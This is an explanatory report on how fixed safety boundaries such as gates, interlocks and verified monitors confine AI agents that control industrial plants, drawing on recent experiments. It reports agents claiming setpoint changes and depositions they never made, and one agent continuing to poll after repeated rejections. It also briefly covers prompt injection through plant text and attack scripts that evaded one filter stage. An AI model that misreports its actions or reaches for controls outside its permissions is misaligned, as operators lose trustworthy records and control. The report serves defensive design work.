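# Fixed safety boundaries around AI agents in industrial control: how they are designed and how they fail

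## What a fixed boundary around an industrial AI agent is

In refineries, waterworks, power stations and large buildings, computers continuously read sensors and adjust valves, motors and heaters while human operators supervise. An AI agent in such a plant is software that uses a learned model to choose actions and can send them as commands towards the equipment. The model may be a large language model or a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward). A fixed boundary is everything that limits what the agent can do to the plant, whatever its model proposes, including the checks on the agent's commands, the rules in the controllers and the separate shutdown equipment.

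Most industrial agents do not yet send commands. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), a paper on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, describes current deployments as monitoring and notification, in which the agent flags a pattern and an operator decides what to do. Krans and Idzikowski expect agents to move on to recommendations that people test in simulation, and later to acting alone in narrow processes. They leave open the question of who defines and owns the line between recommending and acting. A few research groups have already given agents write access to working equipment.

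### From the agent's command to the valve

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, ran language-model agents on an air-handling plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In one task, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber, a measure of how much moisture it holds, to between −24 and −21 °C. The agent could only request a new setpoint, the target value that an ordinary controller has to hold, and had no direct control of the heaters or the humidifier. In one night run, it raised the humidity setpoint from 5 to 6 percent, then lowered it to 5.5 percent after the dew point approached the upper part of the band.

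Conventional equipment does the rest. The new number goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), which, in the description of *PLCWorld* (2026), reads sensor signals and controls devices such as motors and conveyors. The PLC runs regulatory loops. A loop subtracts the measured value from the setpoint to get an error e, works out from the error how far to move a valve or a heater, and starts again. A common rule is

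u = K · (e + (1/T) · ∫ e dt)

where u is the valve opening and K and T are constants that an engineer tunes. The integral adds up past error, so the valve keeps moving until the error has gone. The origin of the setpoint appears nowhere in this calculation: a number from an agent and a number from an operator move the valve in the same way. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, uses the same division of labour on a simulated distillation column, where a language model writes new setpoints every five minutes and the regulatory layer stays as it was.

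Engineers usually place this equipment on the Purdue model, a layered map of industrial computers and networks. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published jointly by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies. An added right-hand column shows what each level contributes to a setpoint change.

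| Level | Equipment | Part in a setpoint change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors, valves, motors | Measures the process and moves it |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Runs the regulatory loop |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens | Sends the setpoint to the controller and displays the result |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as historians (databases of past measurements) | Keeps the record |
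| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Supplies production plans and costs |

Operators normally type setpoints into the supervisory system at level 2, and an agent that writes setpoints does an operator's job there. In Joo and Kim's plant, the agent runs on the server that hosts the operators' web page.

Interlocks and safety instrumented systems (SIS) can also overrule a setpoint. An interlock is a fixed rule that forbids or forces an action in a given machine state. In the simulated chemical plant of *OperAItor* (2026), each interlock watches one process variable and imposes predefined commands when that variable reaches a threshold. The interlock stays on until the variable has returned inside a reset limit and an explicit reset request arrives. An SIS consists of separate sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the plant to a safe state. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control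 Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) ranks a language-model agent below all of these and gives it no authority to execute anything, so whatever the agent sends is only a proposal.

### Two sides, and a verdict that ignores the model

Between the agent's proposal and the PLC, Joo and Kim put what they call an invariant safety layer. It is a gate, a deterministic check that admits or blocks each action. For every command it checks in turn:

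- whether the setpoint is on the list for the current run
- whether the value lies in the permitted range
- whether a person has written to the plant recently
- whether the change respects limits on step size, on hourly and total change, and on the waiting time between changes

If the command passes, the layer writes the value, reads it back and logs it. If not, it logs the refusal.

Over 14 runs, the layer received 61 commands and blocked 25. Of those, fifteen named a setpoint outside the run's list, nine exceeded the limit on total change and one was too large a step. The researchers had told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use or its limits, so the agents learned these restrictions from the refusals. Eleven of the fifteen commands outside the list named the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's own operating knowledge, should be adjusted together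 with the supply-air temperature. Good knowledge of a plant leads an agent towards every control connected with its goal, including those nobody meant it to use. Even with the layer blocking commands, the agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

A boundary of this kind divides the plant into two sides. The agent's side holds the data, tools and settings that the agent may use or change. In this plant, these were a text about the equipment, tools for reading measurements, and requests to change a setpoint. The protected side holds what the agent cannot change: the list, the ranges, the gate's code, the PLC's program and the log. Protecting the log mattered because only a record that the agent could not write gave a reliable account of the run. In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one of these, an agent issued no command for over three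 hours while its responses described five changes, four of them with read-back values.

Independence from the learned policy has an exact meaning. Write π for the policy, o for what the agent observes and a = π(o) for its proposal. The gate computes

verdict = G(x, a)

where x is the state of the plant as the gate knows it. The policy π is not among the inputs of G. If someone swaps the model or retrains it, the proposals change, but the same proposal in the same state still gets the same verdict. The state x has to include more than temperatures and pressures. A limit on total change depends on earlier commands, so the gate keeps counters, and those counters belong to x. An agent can therefore affect later verdicts by using up its allowance, but it cannot affect them by explaining itself well. Joo and Kim ran the same code around two different models, GLM-5.2 and gpt-5.6-sol. That shows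 the arrangement working on one real plant; fourteen runs are far too few to say anything about rare failures of the gate itself.

A second language model that reviews the first one's commands does not meet this definition, because its decisions come from another learned policy, can shift with the wording of the request, and change when its developer retrains it. *Tether* (2026), a paper on monitoring software agents, notes that many production systems use such a reviewer. The reviewer may still catch a bad command that no fixed rule covers.

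Instructions in a prompt are weaker still. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next token, with no internal mechanism to separate the two. It may therefore follow a hostile sentence in a maintenance note instead of the operator's orders. Training the model to prioritize instructions makes this less likely, but he doubts that training will ever eliminate the risk. He advises relying on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

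Training can make an agent's forbidden proposals rare, but it doesn't rule them out. Suppose an agent makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of proposing a forbidden setpoint. The chance of at least one such proposal in a day is 1 − 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 25 percent. If better training made these proposals ten times rarer, the daily chance would fall to about 3 percent, which is still roughly one a month. A gate that blocks the setpoint would stop all of them at either rate, provided that the gate works and the rule covers the case.

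That last condition is why the boundary means the whole set of checks and equipment, not just the gate. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can be enough, because the information it needs arrives at different times. A check can compare a plan with instructions and policy before any sensor data is read. Checking whether present conditions permit the plan requires sensor data, and whether the motion stays within physical limits becomes clear only while it happens. This is a position paper with no experiment, and its running example is a service robot in a care setting, but the argument applies readily to industrial control. A humidity setpoint of 6 percent can be on the list and in range when the gate admits it, and the humidifier can still jam open ten minutes later.

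### In what sense "immutable"

The word covers three separate properties, and a boundary can have one without the others.

The agent cannot change a fixed boundary, because none of its tools, file permissions or network paths reach the limits or the code that applies them.

Retraining the agent cannot change a fixed boundary. Limits that exist only in the model's weights, such as one learned from a penalty for high pressure during training, are therefore not fixed boundaries. Neither are limits that software refits every week to recent operating data, because an agent that runs the plant a little hotter each week would move its own limit without having write access to it.

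People can change the boundary, but only through a separate, controlled procedure, with credentials the agent does not hold. In Joo and Kim's layer, the code was the same in every run, but the researchers configured which setpoint the agent could use for each run.

Nothing in a plant is completely unchangeable. Engineers load new programs into PLCs, replace valves and revise limits when the process changes. They need to be able to do this because a wrong limit that nobody can correct is also a hazard.

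"Immutable boundary" is a description and does not appear to be an established term. The nearest phrase in industry writing is "immutable constraints", in HiveMQ's *Establishing Governance Frameworks for Agentic AI in Industrial Operations*, a post by a software vendor, and it points the other way: the post wants agents to internalize the constraints, which would put them inside the learned policy. The design itself has several established names, depending on the field:

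- *Runtime assurance* is the broad term for checking a system while it operates. It includes Simplex, an older scheme in which a simple trusted controller takes over from a complex one.
- A *safety filter*, in control theory, corrects a proposed action just enough to keep the system in a safe set. Control barrier functions are one mathematical way to build it.
- A *shield*, in reinforcement learning, blocks or replaces actions that would violate a formal specification.
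- *Safety envelope* and *protection layer* are engineers' terms, for the permitted operating region and for one independent safeguard among several.

### Three tests from computer security

The problem of confining a program that nobody fully trusts is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. Until then, defence had mostly meant keeping outsiders out, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs. An agent with permission to write setpoints is in the same position, even if nothing is wrong with it. The panel's answer was to apply the same controls to everyone, so it did not depend on finding out who was malicious.

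A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a matrix with users and programs as rows, resources as columns, and entries such as READ or WRITE. A plant needs a finer check, because an entry that lets an agent write the humidity setpoint would allow both 6 percent and 60 percent. Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor still apply unchanged, and this report uses them to test any boundary.

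*It must always be invoked.* If the check does not apply to some program, Anderson reasoned, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other requirements too. In a plant, this makes every script or engineering laptop that can write directly to a controller part of the boundary. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes this problem in laboratories whose instruments run on EPICS, a widely used control-system toolkit. A lock in the agent's tools covers only what goes through those tools, so a program that opens its own EPICS connection bypasses it. The paper's remedy is to enforce the lock in the common control layer or in firmware, where it covers both routes.

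*The gate must be tamper-proof.* Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, counts changes made by hand as tampering, as well as changes made by a program. A gate that the agent cannot edit therefore still fails this requirement if anyone passing the cabinet can alter it.

*It must be small enough to verify.* Analysis and tests have to cover it completely. The panel had seen teams of hired attackers break into every system they tried, and Anderson pointed out that even a failed attack would have left the system's security unknown. In *Tether*, developers write the rules for an agent's actions in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and compile the verified rules directly into the monitor. Joo and Kim's list of comparisons is short enough for an engineer to read line by line. Every refinement of a gate, such as a simulation of the plant or a learned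 estimate of its state, makes verification harder.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine of the time, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But the operating system did much of its work for users in a mode that suspended this check, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor fixes that problem, but the monitor then contains between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Successful break-ins had already shown that it was not tamper-proof. Someone defending a weak boundary in a plant can likewise redraw it to meet one requirement, but the redrawn boundary will often fail another.

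Rules written in a prompt meet none of the three requirements. Nothing forces the model to consult the rules before it acts, other text in the prompt can override them, and nobody can completely analyse a model with billions of parameters. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about coding agents.

Anderson also stated that the reference monitor depends on correct identification of users, physical protection of the machine, secure communications and working hardware. He thought hardware faults had little effect on security, apart from a few isolated incidents. That assumption is much harder to rely on in a plant, where the gate gets the state x only through instruments. If a temperature sensor sticks at 80 °C while the vessel heats to 120 °C, a gate that passes all three tests will keep admitting commands that are safe at 80 °C.

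## What the agent may touch and what is kept from it

Joo and Kim let their agents read measurements and request setpoints. Anyone who installs such an agent also has to decide on several other kinds of access, from alarms to passwords. One mistake can undo the other restrictions. For example, an agent that is only supposed to request setpoints has an engineer's authority if it also holds an engineer's password.

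*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail what an agent could and could not control. The language-model agent was allowed to write and start recipes on a sputtering machine, which coats glass with layers a few nanometres thick.

### Nine kinds of access

Reading data carries risks, though most designs give agents broad read access because an agent with a poor view of the plant makes poor proposals. Plant text can contain hostile instructions, a threat that *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* calls credible. Some documents are also worth stealing. CISA and its partner agencies list network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information among the data with lasting value to an attacker, and an agent that adjusts humidity does not need them.

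Agents can usually act on the process only by proposing setpoints. A setpoint is a single number that a gate can compare with a range, and if the agent stops responding, the conventional control loop keeps holding the last value. On Rosenthal's simulated distillation column, the language model returns two target compositions and a written rationale. A fixed program checks that the two numbers are physically possible and in the right order, and then a gate tests them in simulation.

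Conventional controllers, rather than the agent, normally move the actuators, partly because the timing must be precise. In the sputtering machine, even an ordinary Windows workstation can't time the shutter that sets each layer's thickness accurately enough, so programmable motor controllers operate it. An agent with direct access to a valve also bypasses the control loop that would have corrected a bad choice.

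Control logic belongs on the protected side because a PLC's program often contains interlocks as well as control loops, and an agent that can load a new program can delete the interlocks meant to stop it. Language models can still help to write these programs. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) cites earlier work in which a model drafted PLC code from plain-language requests and improved it using a verifier's feedback. The model doesn't need a connection to the plant to draft code, so an engineer can review the draft and load it.

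There is good reason not to let an agent change its limits, because it runs into a limit when that limit blocks its goal. Joo and Kim's layer blocked nine commands for exceeding the cap on total change. An agent able to edit that cap could have carried out all nine.

Alarms are meant to get a person to look at something, and an agent that silences one removes the prompt to look. Several of the sputtering agent's tools let it read alarms, but none lets it reset them. The drawback is that alarms stay on the active list until an operator clears them, so the agent can tell from the list that something went wrong since the last reset, but not whether it is still wrong.

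The other restrictions depend on the agent's credentials. The sputtering agent's key has a fixed permission level, which an installation-wide ceiling can lower but never raise. CISA and its partners advise giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from ordinary machine and user accounts. Copying credentials can cause problems even without an attacker. During one deposition, the sputtering agent's process stopped because it was using a copy of another session's credentials and that session had renewed them first.

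An agent can keep a notebook but should not write the plant's log, as the invented setpoint changes in Joo and Kim's runs showed. Penkov and colleagues saw milder cases, in which their agent claimed that the machine had deposited part of a layer when it had deposited nothing, and that the gas had reached a pressure it had not reached. Neither claim entered a recipe.

The measurements used to score the agent need separate protection, because an accurate log of commands does not show whether the product is good. Penkov and colleagues cite a simulated coating experiment in which an agent scored its own success and could settle on recipes that left the surface incompletely coated. In their own study, people entered every measurement used for scoring.

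### A sputtering machine with 17 tools

In magnetron sputtering, a plasma knocks atoms off a solid source and the atoms settle on a surface nearby. The target was an X-ray mirror of 30 pairs of layers, ruthenium and carbon, with each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The thickness of a pair is the mirror's period, and it determines which wavelength the mirror reflects at a given angle. A recipe controls thickness through time:

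t = d / r

where d is the wanted thickness, r the deposition rate and t how long the shutter stays open. Each mirror needed about 5.38 nanometres of carbon per pair. At the recorded rate of 0.0403 nanometres a second, that takes 133.4 seconds. The same sum for ruthenium gives 31.3 seconds.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 at first and on Claude Fable 5.1 from the second chamber run. It reached the machine through 17 tools, offered over the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to software. Penkov and colleagues sort the tools into three tiers, each of which includes the one before it:

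- *Read* has 12 tools for inspecting devices, interlocks, alarms, readings and past runs.
- *Recipe* adds four, for validating, uploading, starting and aborting a recipe.
- *Manual* adds one, for sending a command directly to a device.

The agent held a Recipe key, so it could not switch on a power supply by direct command, but it could write a recipe that did so. It therefore had a good deal of authority over the hardware and had to use that authority through a complete program, which the machine validates before saving and keeps with the run's log.

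The control application enforces these limits on the server. It checks each command against the tier of the key sent with it and rejects any command above that tier before it reaches the hardware. Interlocks act on the path that the agent shares with the operators' panels, so an interlock that stops an operator also stops the agent.

A PLC runs the vacuum and gas subsystems. According to the main text, the workstation can read their state but cannot command them. The paper is inconsistent about the gas subsystem, however. The caption to its control diagram describes that subsystem as accessible to both the PLC and the workstation, and its list of the agent's decisions includes opening and closing valves. Anyone copying the design would need to check the wiring and the code to find out which account is right.

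The laboratory's electronic notebook had its own server-side check. The agent could read and write only one project, which was empty at the start. The server refused requests for anything outside that project in the same way as requests for records that did not exist. Before the campaign, the team used the agent's own account to search for the reference mirrors and found nothing.

A second language-model session had wider access. It read the archive, derived the deposition rates and later passed the measured results to the agent as numbers. A learned model was therefore doing part of the work on the protected side, and if it had made an arithmetic error, the agent would have received that error as a fact about the machine. The second session did not measure or fit the mirrors.

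Before any deposition, the team fixed 3 percent as the largest acceptable error in the period. The agent's first recipe produced two mirrors, 20.5 and 19.6 percent too thick per pair. Carbon was arriving about 30 percent faster than the recorded rate. The agent then fitted a new model to the two measurements:

d = r · (t − t₀)

where t₀ is a dead time of about six seconds at the start of each layer, during which the model assumes no growth. It cut the carbon time to 103.6 seconds and lengthened the ruthenium time to 37.3 seconds. The next mirror was 2.26 percent off, and after a second correction the error was 0.79 percent.

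The agent could therefore learn from a measurement it could not alter, but how well it learned is less certain. Three earlier mirrors that people had made with identical timings differed by 1.7 percent, so chance could explain the whole improvement from 2.26 to 0.79. The study covers one chamber, one pair of materials and four scored mirrors. The team also planned to deposit a human-written recipe in the new format as a control but never did.

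Penkov and colleagues state that nobody deliberately tried to break the boundary. They contrast this with a physics laboratory that ran 1,932 attack scripts against the filter on its trapped-ion machine and found that attacks could evade one stage of the filter. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software and the notebook. The paper discloses this and lists defects in both products.

### Four hazards of the interface

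Some of those defects illustrate hazards that Penkov and colleagues expect in any interface through which an agent commands hardware.

A successful reply to a command may mean only that the software accepted the request. An interlock can still block the action afterwards, and only the event log will show this. So after each command, the agent has to make a second call to read the device's state.

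If the connection drops after the agent sends a command, the machine may or may not have carried it out, and sending the command again could toggle a valve twice. The tool server retries only read requests, so the agent has to check the machine's state itself.

Failures can also be silent or slow. The software accepted one form of the manual power-supply command but discarded it without logging anything, so the caller treated the supply as on. An abort request returns at once, but the shutdown it starts takes about 30 seconds, and an open dialog box on the operator's screen can stall the shutdown until somebody closes the box.

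Lastly, readings can go out of date without warning. In the first chamber run, the power-supply reading stayed at an old value while the supplies delivered no voltage, so the agent could not tell that there was no plasma. Penkov, who was standing at the machine, could see this and ordered the abort. The interface can also disappear without warning, and the agent cannot tell whether the cause is a disabled server, a missing key or an absent licence.

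A gate on the same interface has the same problems. If it counts accepted commands towards an hourly limit, it will miscount whenever an interlock later blocks one. Joo and Kim's layer reads each setpoint back after writing it, which detects failed writes but not a heater that doesn't respond to its new setpoint.

### A valid recipe can still make a bad mirror

The recipe used for the two mirrors that were 20 percent off had passed validation with no findings. The checks covered whether the recipe was well formed and what its commands could do to the machine, but they did not model the film.

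Stricter checks of the same kind would not have caught the error. Suppose the validator had calculated each layer's thickness from the recipe and rejected anything more than 3 percent from the target. It would have multiplied 133.4 seconds by the recorded carbon rate, got 5.38 nanometres and passed the recipe. The recorded rate was wrong, and the check would have used it just as the agent did.

Other mistakes also got through. One run completed every step on an empty holder, because the operator had not loaded the glass and the machine has no sensor for it. The ruthenium base layer came out at about 13 nanometres instead of 19.7 in all four scored mirrors. While preparing the agent's instructions, Penkov also found that the machine's configuration had the labels for the argon and nitrogen valves swapped. Until he corrected them, every recipe tested on the machine's emulator matched the configuration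 but was wrong for the real machine, and the safety layer could not detect the error.

Two measurements outside the layer exposed the faults. A same-day optical check revealed the empty holder by finding a bare substrate, and X-ray reflectivity, measured outside the laboratory, found both thickness errors. A bad mirror wastes some chamber time, but a waterworks that doses a chemical from an outdated calibration could pass checks equivalent to the layer's and send the water out. Whether quality is measured before or after release therefore matters as much as who records it.

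### How close a model should come to the loop

Engineers disagree about how much of the control task a learned model should have at all.

The most cautious approach keeps AI out of the control loop. The model reads and advises, and people or conventional software act. The model sends no commands, so there is no risk of a gate admitting a bad one from it. This approach also matches much current practice with language models. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, an article on Yokogawa's industrial AI, reports that generative AI can produce recommendations from operating data, "though not yet for closed-loop control". Joo and Kim's experiment shows that closed-loop control is now technically possible, so the quote describes the market rather than a technical limit. Advice can still do harm, since an operator may act on a reading the model invented.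 Waiting for a person also loses much of the benefit of small, frequent adjustments.

A second approach lets the model choose targets but leaves the regulatory loops unchanged. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* argues that language models are unsuitable as direct controllers because they may invent component names or ignore an actuator's limits. It argues that they are useful after a fault that no rule covers, when recovery requires combining information from alarms, procedures and drawings. The tutorial recommends conventional methods when a rule base already covers the faults or the plant needs a response within milliseconds.

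Rosenthal's results support a similar division of work. He compared an agent without a gate to model predictive control, a standard method that plans moves with a mathematical model of the process. When the column had to reach a new target far from its normal operating point, the agent's accumulated error in the best group of cases was at most about 36 percent of the conventional controller's. The agent's error was about ten times the controller's when the column only had to hold steady against a disturbance, and this result also held with a second language model. These results come from one simulated column, but they are a reason not to give an agent the steady work that existing loops already do well.

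Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, go further and put language-model agents inside the loops. Each agent looks after one controlled variable and knows its setpoint and priority. A fixed network of selectors resolves conflicts. A selector is an old and very simple device in process control. If a temperature agent in a barn asks for the fan at 40 percent and a humidity agent asks for 60, a MAX selector computes

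u = max(40, 60) = 60

and the fan runs at 60 percent. Neither agent can argue with this rule, and an engineer can work out in advance which request wins in every conflict.

They tested the idea in a four-day dairy barn ventilation scenario, using a small language model that ran offline on a consumer graphics card and made a decision every five minutes. They claim that the orchestrator, the component that holds the selectors, resolves every conflict deterministically whatever the agents produce. That claim fits the version of the orchestrator built as a chain of rules. They also tried a version in which a second language model acts as orchestrator, where resolving any conflict left to that model's judgement would depend on another learned policy.

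A selector with fixed rules can still pass on a bad request. If the humidity agent wrongly requests 100 percent on a freezing night, the MAX selector passes on 100. A higher-priority loop that protects the minimum temperature could override it, but in this design a language model runs that loop too. A deterministic selector therefore needs a separate limit on the values that agents can propose.

Vyas and Mercangöz also brought a language model close to the hardware, using it to set the power of two heaters on a laboratory rig. A simulation and a validator checked each choice, and the system used a conservative fallback if none was valid. It performed about as well as a classical controller. Both researchers later co-wrote the tutorial that advises against language models as direct controllers. The two papers are compatible, because equal performance on a small heater is a weak reason to replace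 a controller that is cheaper, faster and easier to verify. On present evidence, the case for language models is strongest in the middle position, because they add something when targets have to change but very little when a loop only has to hold them.

### Where human approval belongs

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its eight partner agencies falls between the first two positions. It is voluntary, and it is firmest about physical safety. It advises that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, and that people remain responsible for functional safety. In practice, this places the shutdown system and its trip limits among the parts protected from the agent.

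For ordinary control, the agencies advise plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because when an AI system acts directly on a process, trouble can escalate before an operator knows about it. Where an AI system does update control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of machine state to determine when a person steps in. They also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and contracts that let the operator switch off AI features built into a vendor's equipment.

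On networks, the agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the AI system never needs a standing connection into the plant. Where data must go on to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and an audited holding area. This arrangement suits an adviser. An agent that writes setpoints needs some path back, and strict one-way flow would rule it out. The owner then has to choose between a person who carries each recommendation across and a narrow return channel that ends at the gate. (Other routes to the equipment need their own treatment.)

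Whether a person can approve each action depends on how many there are. Joo and Kim's agents averaged about four commands a run, few enough for an operator to examine each one. An agent that proposes a change every five minutes sends hundreds a day, and few operators would study the two-hundredth as closely as the first. The agencies also warn that reliance on AI erodes the skills operators need to judge it.

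It makes more sense to reserve approval for actions that are rare, consequential or hard to undo. The trapped-ion laboratory that Penkov and colleagues cite does this with tokens. Ordinary operations get a token automatically after passing a hardware simulation, but a person must issue the token for a sensitive operation.

The sputtering study required human approval in two ways, but only one was enforced by software. The written rules required a person to authorize a new material pair or a change of source, but no interlock enforced them. The control software rejected uploads until an operator switched it to remote mode. After it rejected three uploads, the agent kept checking for remote mode instead of stopping as its instructions required. This had no effect on the machine, because the software blocked uploads whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

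People also made errors, such as forgetting the glass. Penkov, however, made a rescue by noticing the missing plasma, which he could do because he was looking at the machine. An approver who sees only the agent's account of the plant cannot independently spot a stale reading, so the approval screen should show the instruments and the log beside the proposal.

### Learned control in working plants

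Reinforcement-learning systems have directly controlled working equipment for years, mostly without a person approving each action. Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known early case. In 2018, its subsidiary DeepMind reported that a learned system had moved from advising operators to controlling the cooling directly, with average energy savings of about 30 percent. Every five minutes, a cloud service read the sensors and chose new actions. It checked these actions against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked them again on arrival. The agent could not change that local system, the operators' right to leave AI control at any time, or the conventional rules that then took over. In 2022, DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9 and 13 percent in live trials at two commercial facilities, run with the building-systems company Trane.

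Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has applied a similar approach to chemical processing. Its agents use a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP, which it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* traces the first project to a 2020 decision to test whether AI could control a plant directly. It reports that the system at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi is still in use, on a process that had been difficult to automate.

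The larger case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents were controlling the removal of acid gases there. The process washes carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas with a liquid called amine, then uses steam to clean the amine for reuse. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. Yokogawa, the supplier, reported initial results of 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use, about 5 percent less electricity use, and far less manual intervention, while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

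Yokogawa says little about what is kept from the agents, only that it connected them to its CENTUM VP control system to use the plant's existing safety functions, which suggests that interlocks and shutdown equipment were left in place. The announcement does not specify whether the agents write setpoints or valve positions, what limits apply to them, or who can change those limits. The public account leaves the boundary almost entirely undescribed, even though a failure at this gas plant could injure people. A laboratory making X-ray mirrors, by comparison, has published the permissions of every tool its agent can use.

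## How the limits are written: ranges, interlocks and recoverable states

An agent that may only request setpoints can still request a harmful one, so engineers must specify which requests the gate should admit. The simplest limit is a single number. Stronger limits depend on the state of the plant and on how long its equipment takes to stop.

An invented example shows the difference. A tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and overflows at a level of 4.0 metres. An agent sets the inflow q, up to 2 cubic metres a minute. Water normally leaves through an outlet, but the outlet may block at any time, and the limits have to protect the tank when it does. When the inflow has to stop, the system takes one minute to react, and the valve then closes at a steady rate, taking three minutes from full flow.

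### Four kinds of limit on one tank

The weakest limit is a range on a value. A range of 0 to 2 cubic metres per minute on the inflow stops the agent from requesting more than the pipe can carry, but it does not stop the tank from overflowing. If the outlet blocks when the level is 2 metres, full flow fills the remaining 20 cubic metres in ten minutes, even though every request during that time is in range.

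A limit on the rate of change prevents sudden jumps and gives an operator time to notice a trend. But if the agent may change the inflow once every five minutes, by at most 0.5 cubic metres a minute, it can still go from zero to full in four steps. Joo and Kim's layer also capped the total change, which stops small steps from adding up. A rate limit can do harm if it applies in both directions. Cutting the inflow from full to zero would take 15 minutes, during which 15 cubic metres would enter, enough to raise the level by 1.5 metres. For this tank, the rate limit should apply only to increases.

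An interlock forces or blocks an action depending on the machine's state. For example, a rule could close the inlet whenever the outlet pump is off. That rule covers a stopped pump but not a blocked pipe while the pump is running, so an interlock on the liquid level is better. A permissive is a related condition that must hold before an action may start. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a single validator that checks a language-model agent's actions against interlocks, permissives and operating ranges, and also checks how fast, how far and how often each actuator moves.

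The level at which the interlock should act is less obvious than it looks. A trip at 3.9 metres seems cautious for a tank that overflows at 4.0, but at full flow it comes far too late. During the reaction minute, q cubic metres enter. The valve then closes at 2/3 of a cubic metre a minute each minute, so it needs 1.5q minutes, and the average flow over that time is q/2. That adds another 0.75q² cubic metres. Dividing the total by the floor area gives the highest level h at which a stop still works:

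h ≤ 4 − (q + 0.75q²)/10

| Inflow (m³/min) | Enters during reaction (m³) | Enters while the valve closes (m³) | Highest level for a stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 3.93 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 3.825 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.69 | 3.68 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

At full flow, 5 more cubic metres enter after the decision to stop, so the decision has to come at 3.5 metres. The gate also has to use the larger of the present flow and the requested flow. Otherwise an agent running at full flow at 3.6 metres could request a flow of 1 and pass the test for q = 1, even though the inflow could no longer be stopped in time.

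A fixed interlock at 3.5 metres would be safe at every flow, and an engineer could verify it at a glance. But it would leave some capacity unused, since at a flow of 1 the tank could safely fill to 3.825 metres. The fixed number is probably the better choice for one water tank, while the formula becomes worthwhile when the lost capacity is expensive.

### Safe, recoverable and forward invariant

The tank's state is its level and inflow. The *safe set* contains every state in which the level is at most 4.0 metres. The *recoverable set* is the smaller set of states that satisfy the formula. At 3.8 metres and full flow, the tank is safe but not recoverable. Nothing has spilled yet, but if the outlet is blocked, an overflow is unavoidable.

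A set is *forward invariant* if a plant that starts inside it stays inside it from then on. A boundary needs this property because the plant could otherwise drift out of the good states. The tank's safe set is not forward invariant while the agent can choose any flow. A gate keeps the level at or below 4.0 metres if it orders a stop by the time the tank reaches the edge of the recoverable set.

Strictly, the formula needs one more variable. During the reaction minute, the level rises while the flow stays the same, so a tank that started exactly on the limit moves past it, although the stop is under way and will succeed. Let r be the part of the reaction minute that remains. It equals 1 until the stop command and then counts down to 0:

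h ≤ 4 − (q·r + 0.75q²)/10

With r included, the set is forward invariant during the stop. The gate therefore has to remember when it gave the command.

The limit also depends on how often the gate checks the level. If it checked only when the agent made a new request, every five minutes, full flow could add a metre between checks, and the limit would have to drop from 3.5 to 2.5 metres. If the gate checks every second, the level can rise only about 3 millimetres between checks.

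### Control barrier functions

Control theory has a general method for turning a safe set into a limit on each command, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives an overview of it. The method starts with a function b of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside.

It is easiest to see on a simpler tank whose valve moves instantly. There, b = 4 − h is the room left in the tank, in metres, and with the outlet blocked it shrinks by q/10 a minute. A theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s requires only that b does not decrease at the edge of the set. Some later methods forbade b to decrease anywhere, which would mean that the level in this tank could never rise. The modern condition lies between the two:

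db/dt ≥ −α(b)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The room left may shrink quickly when there is plenty of it, more slowly near the edge, and not at all on the edge. With α(b) = 0.4b, the condition for the tank becomes

q ≤ 4 · (4 − h)

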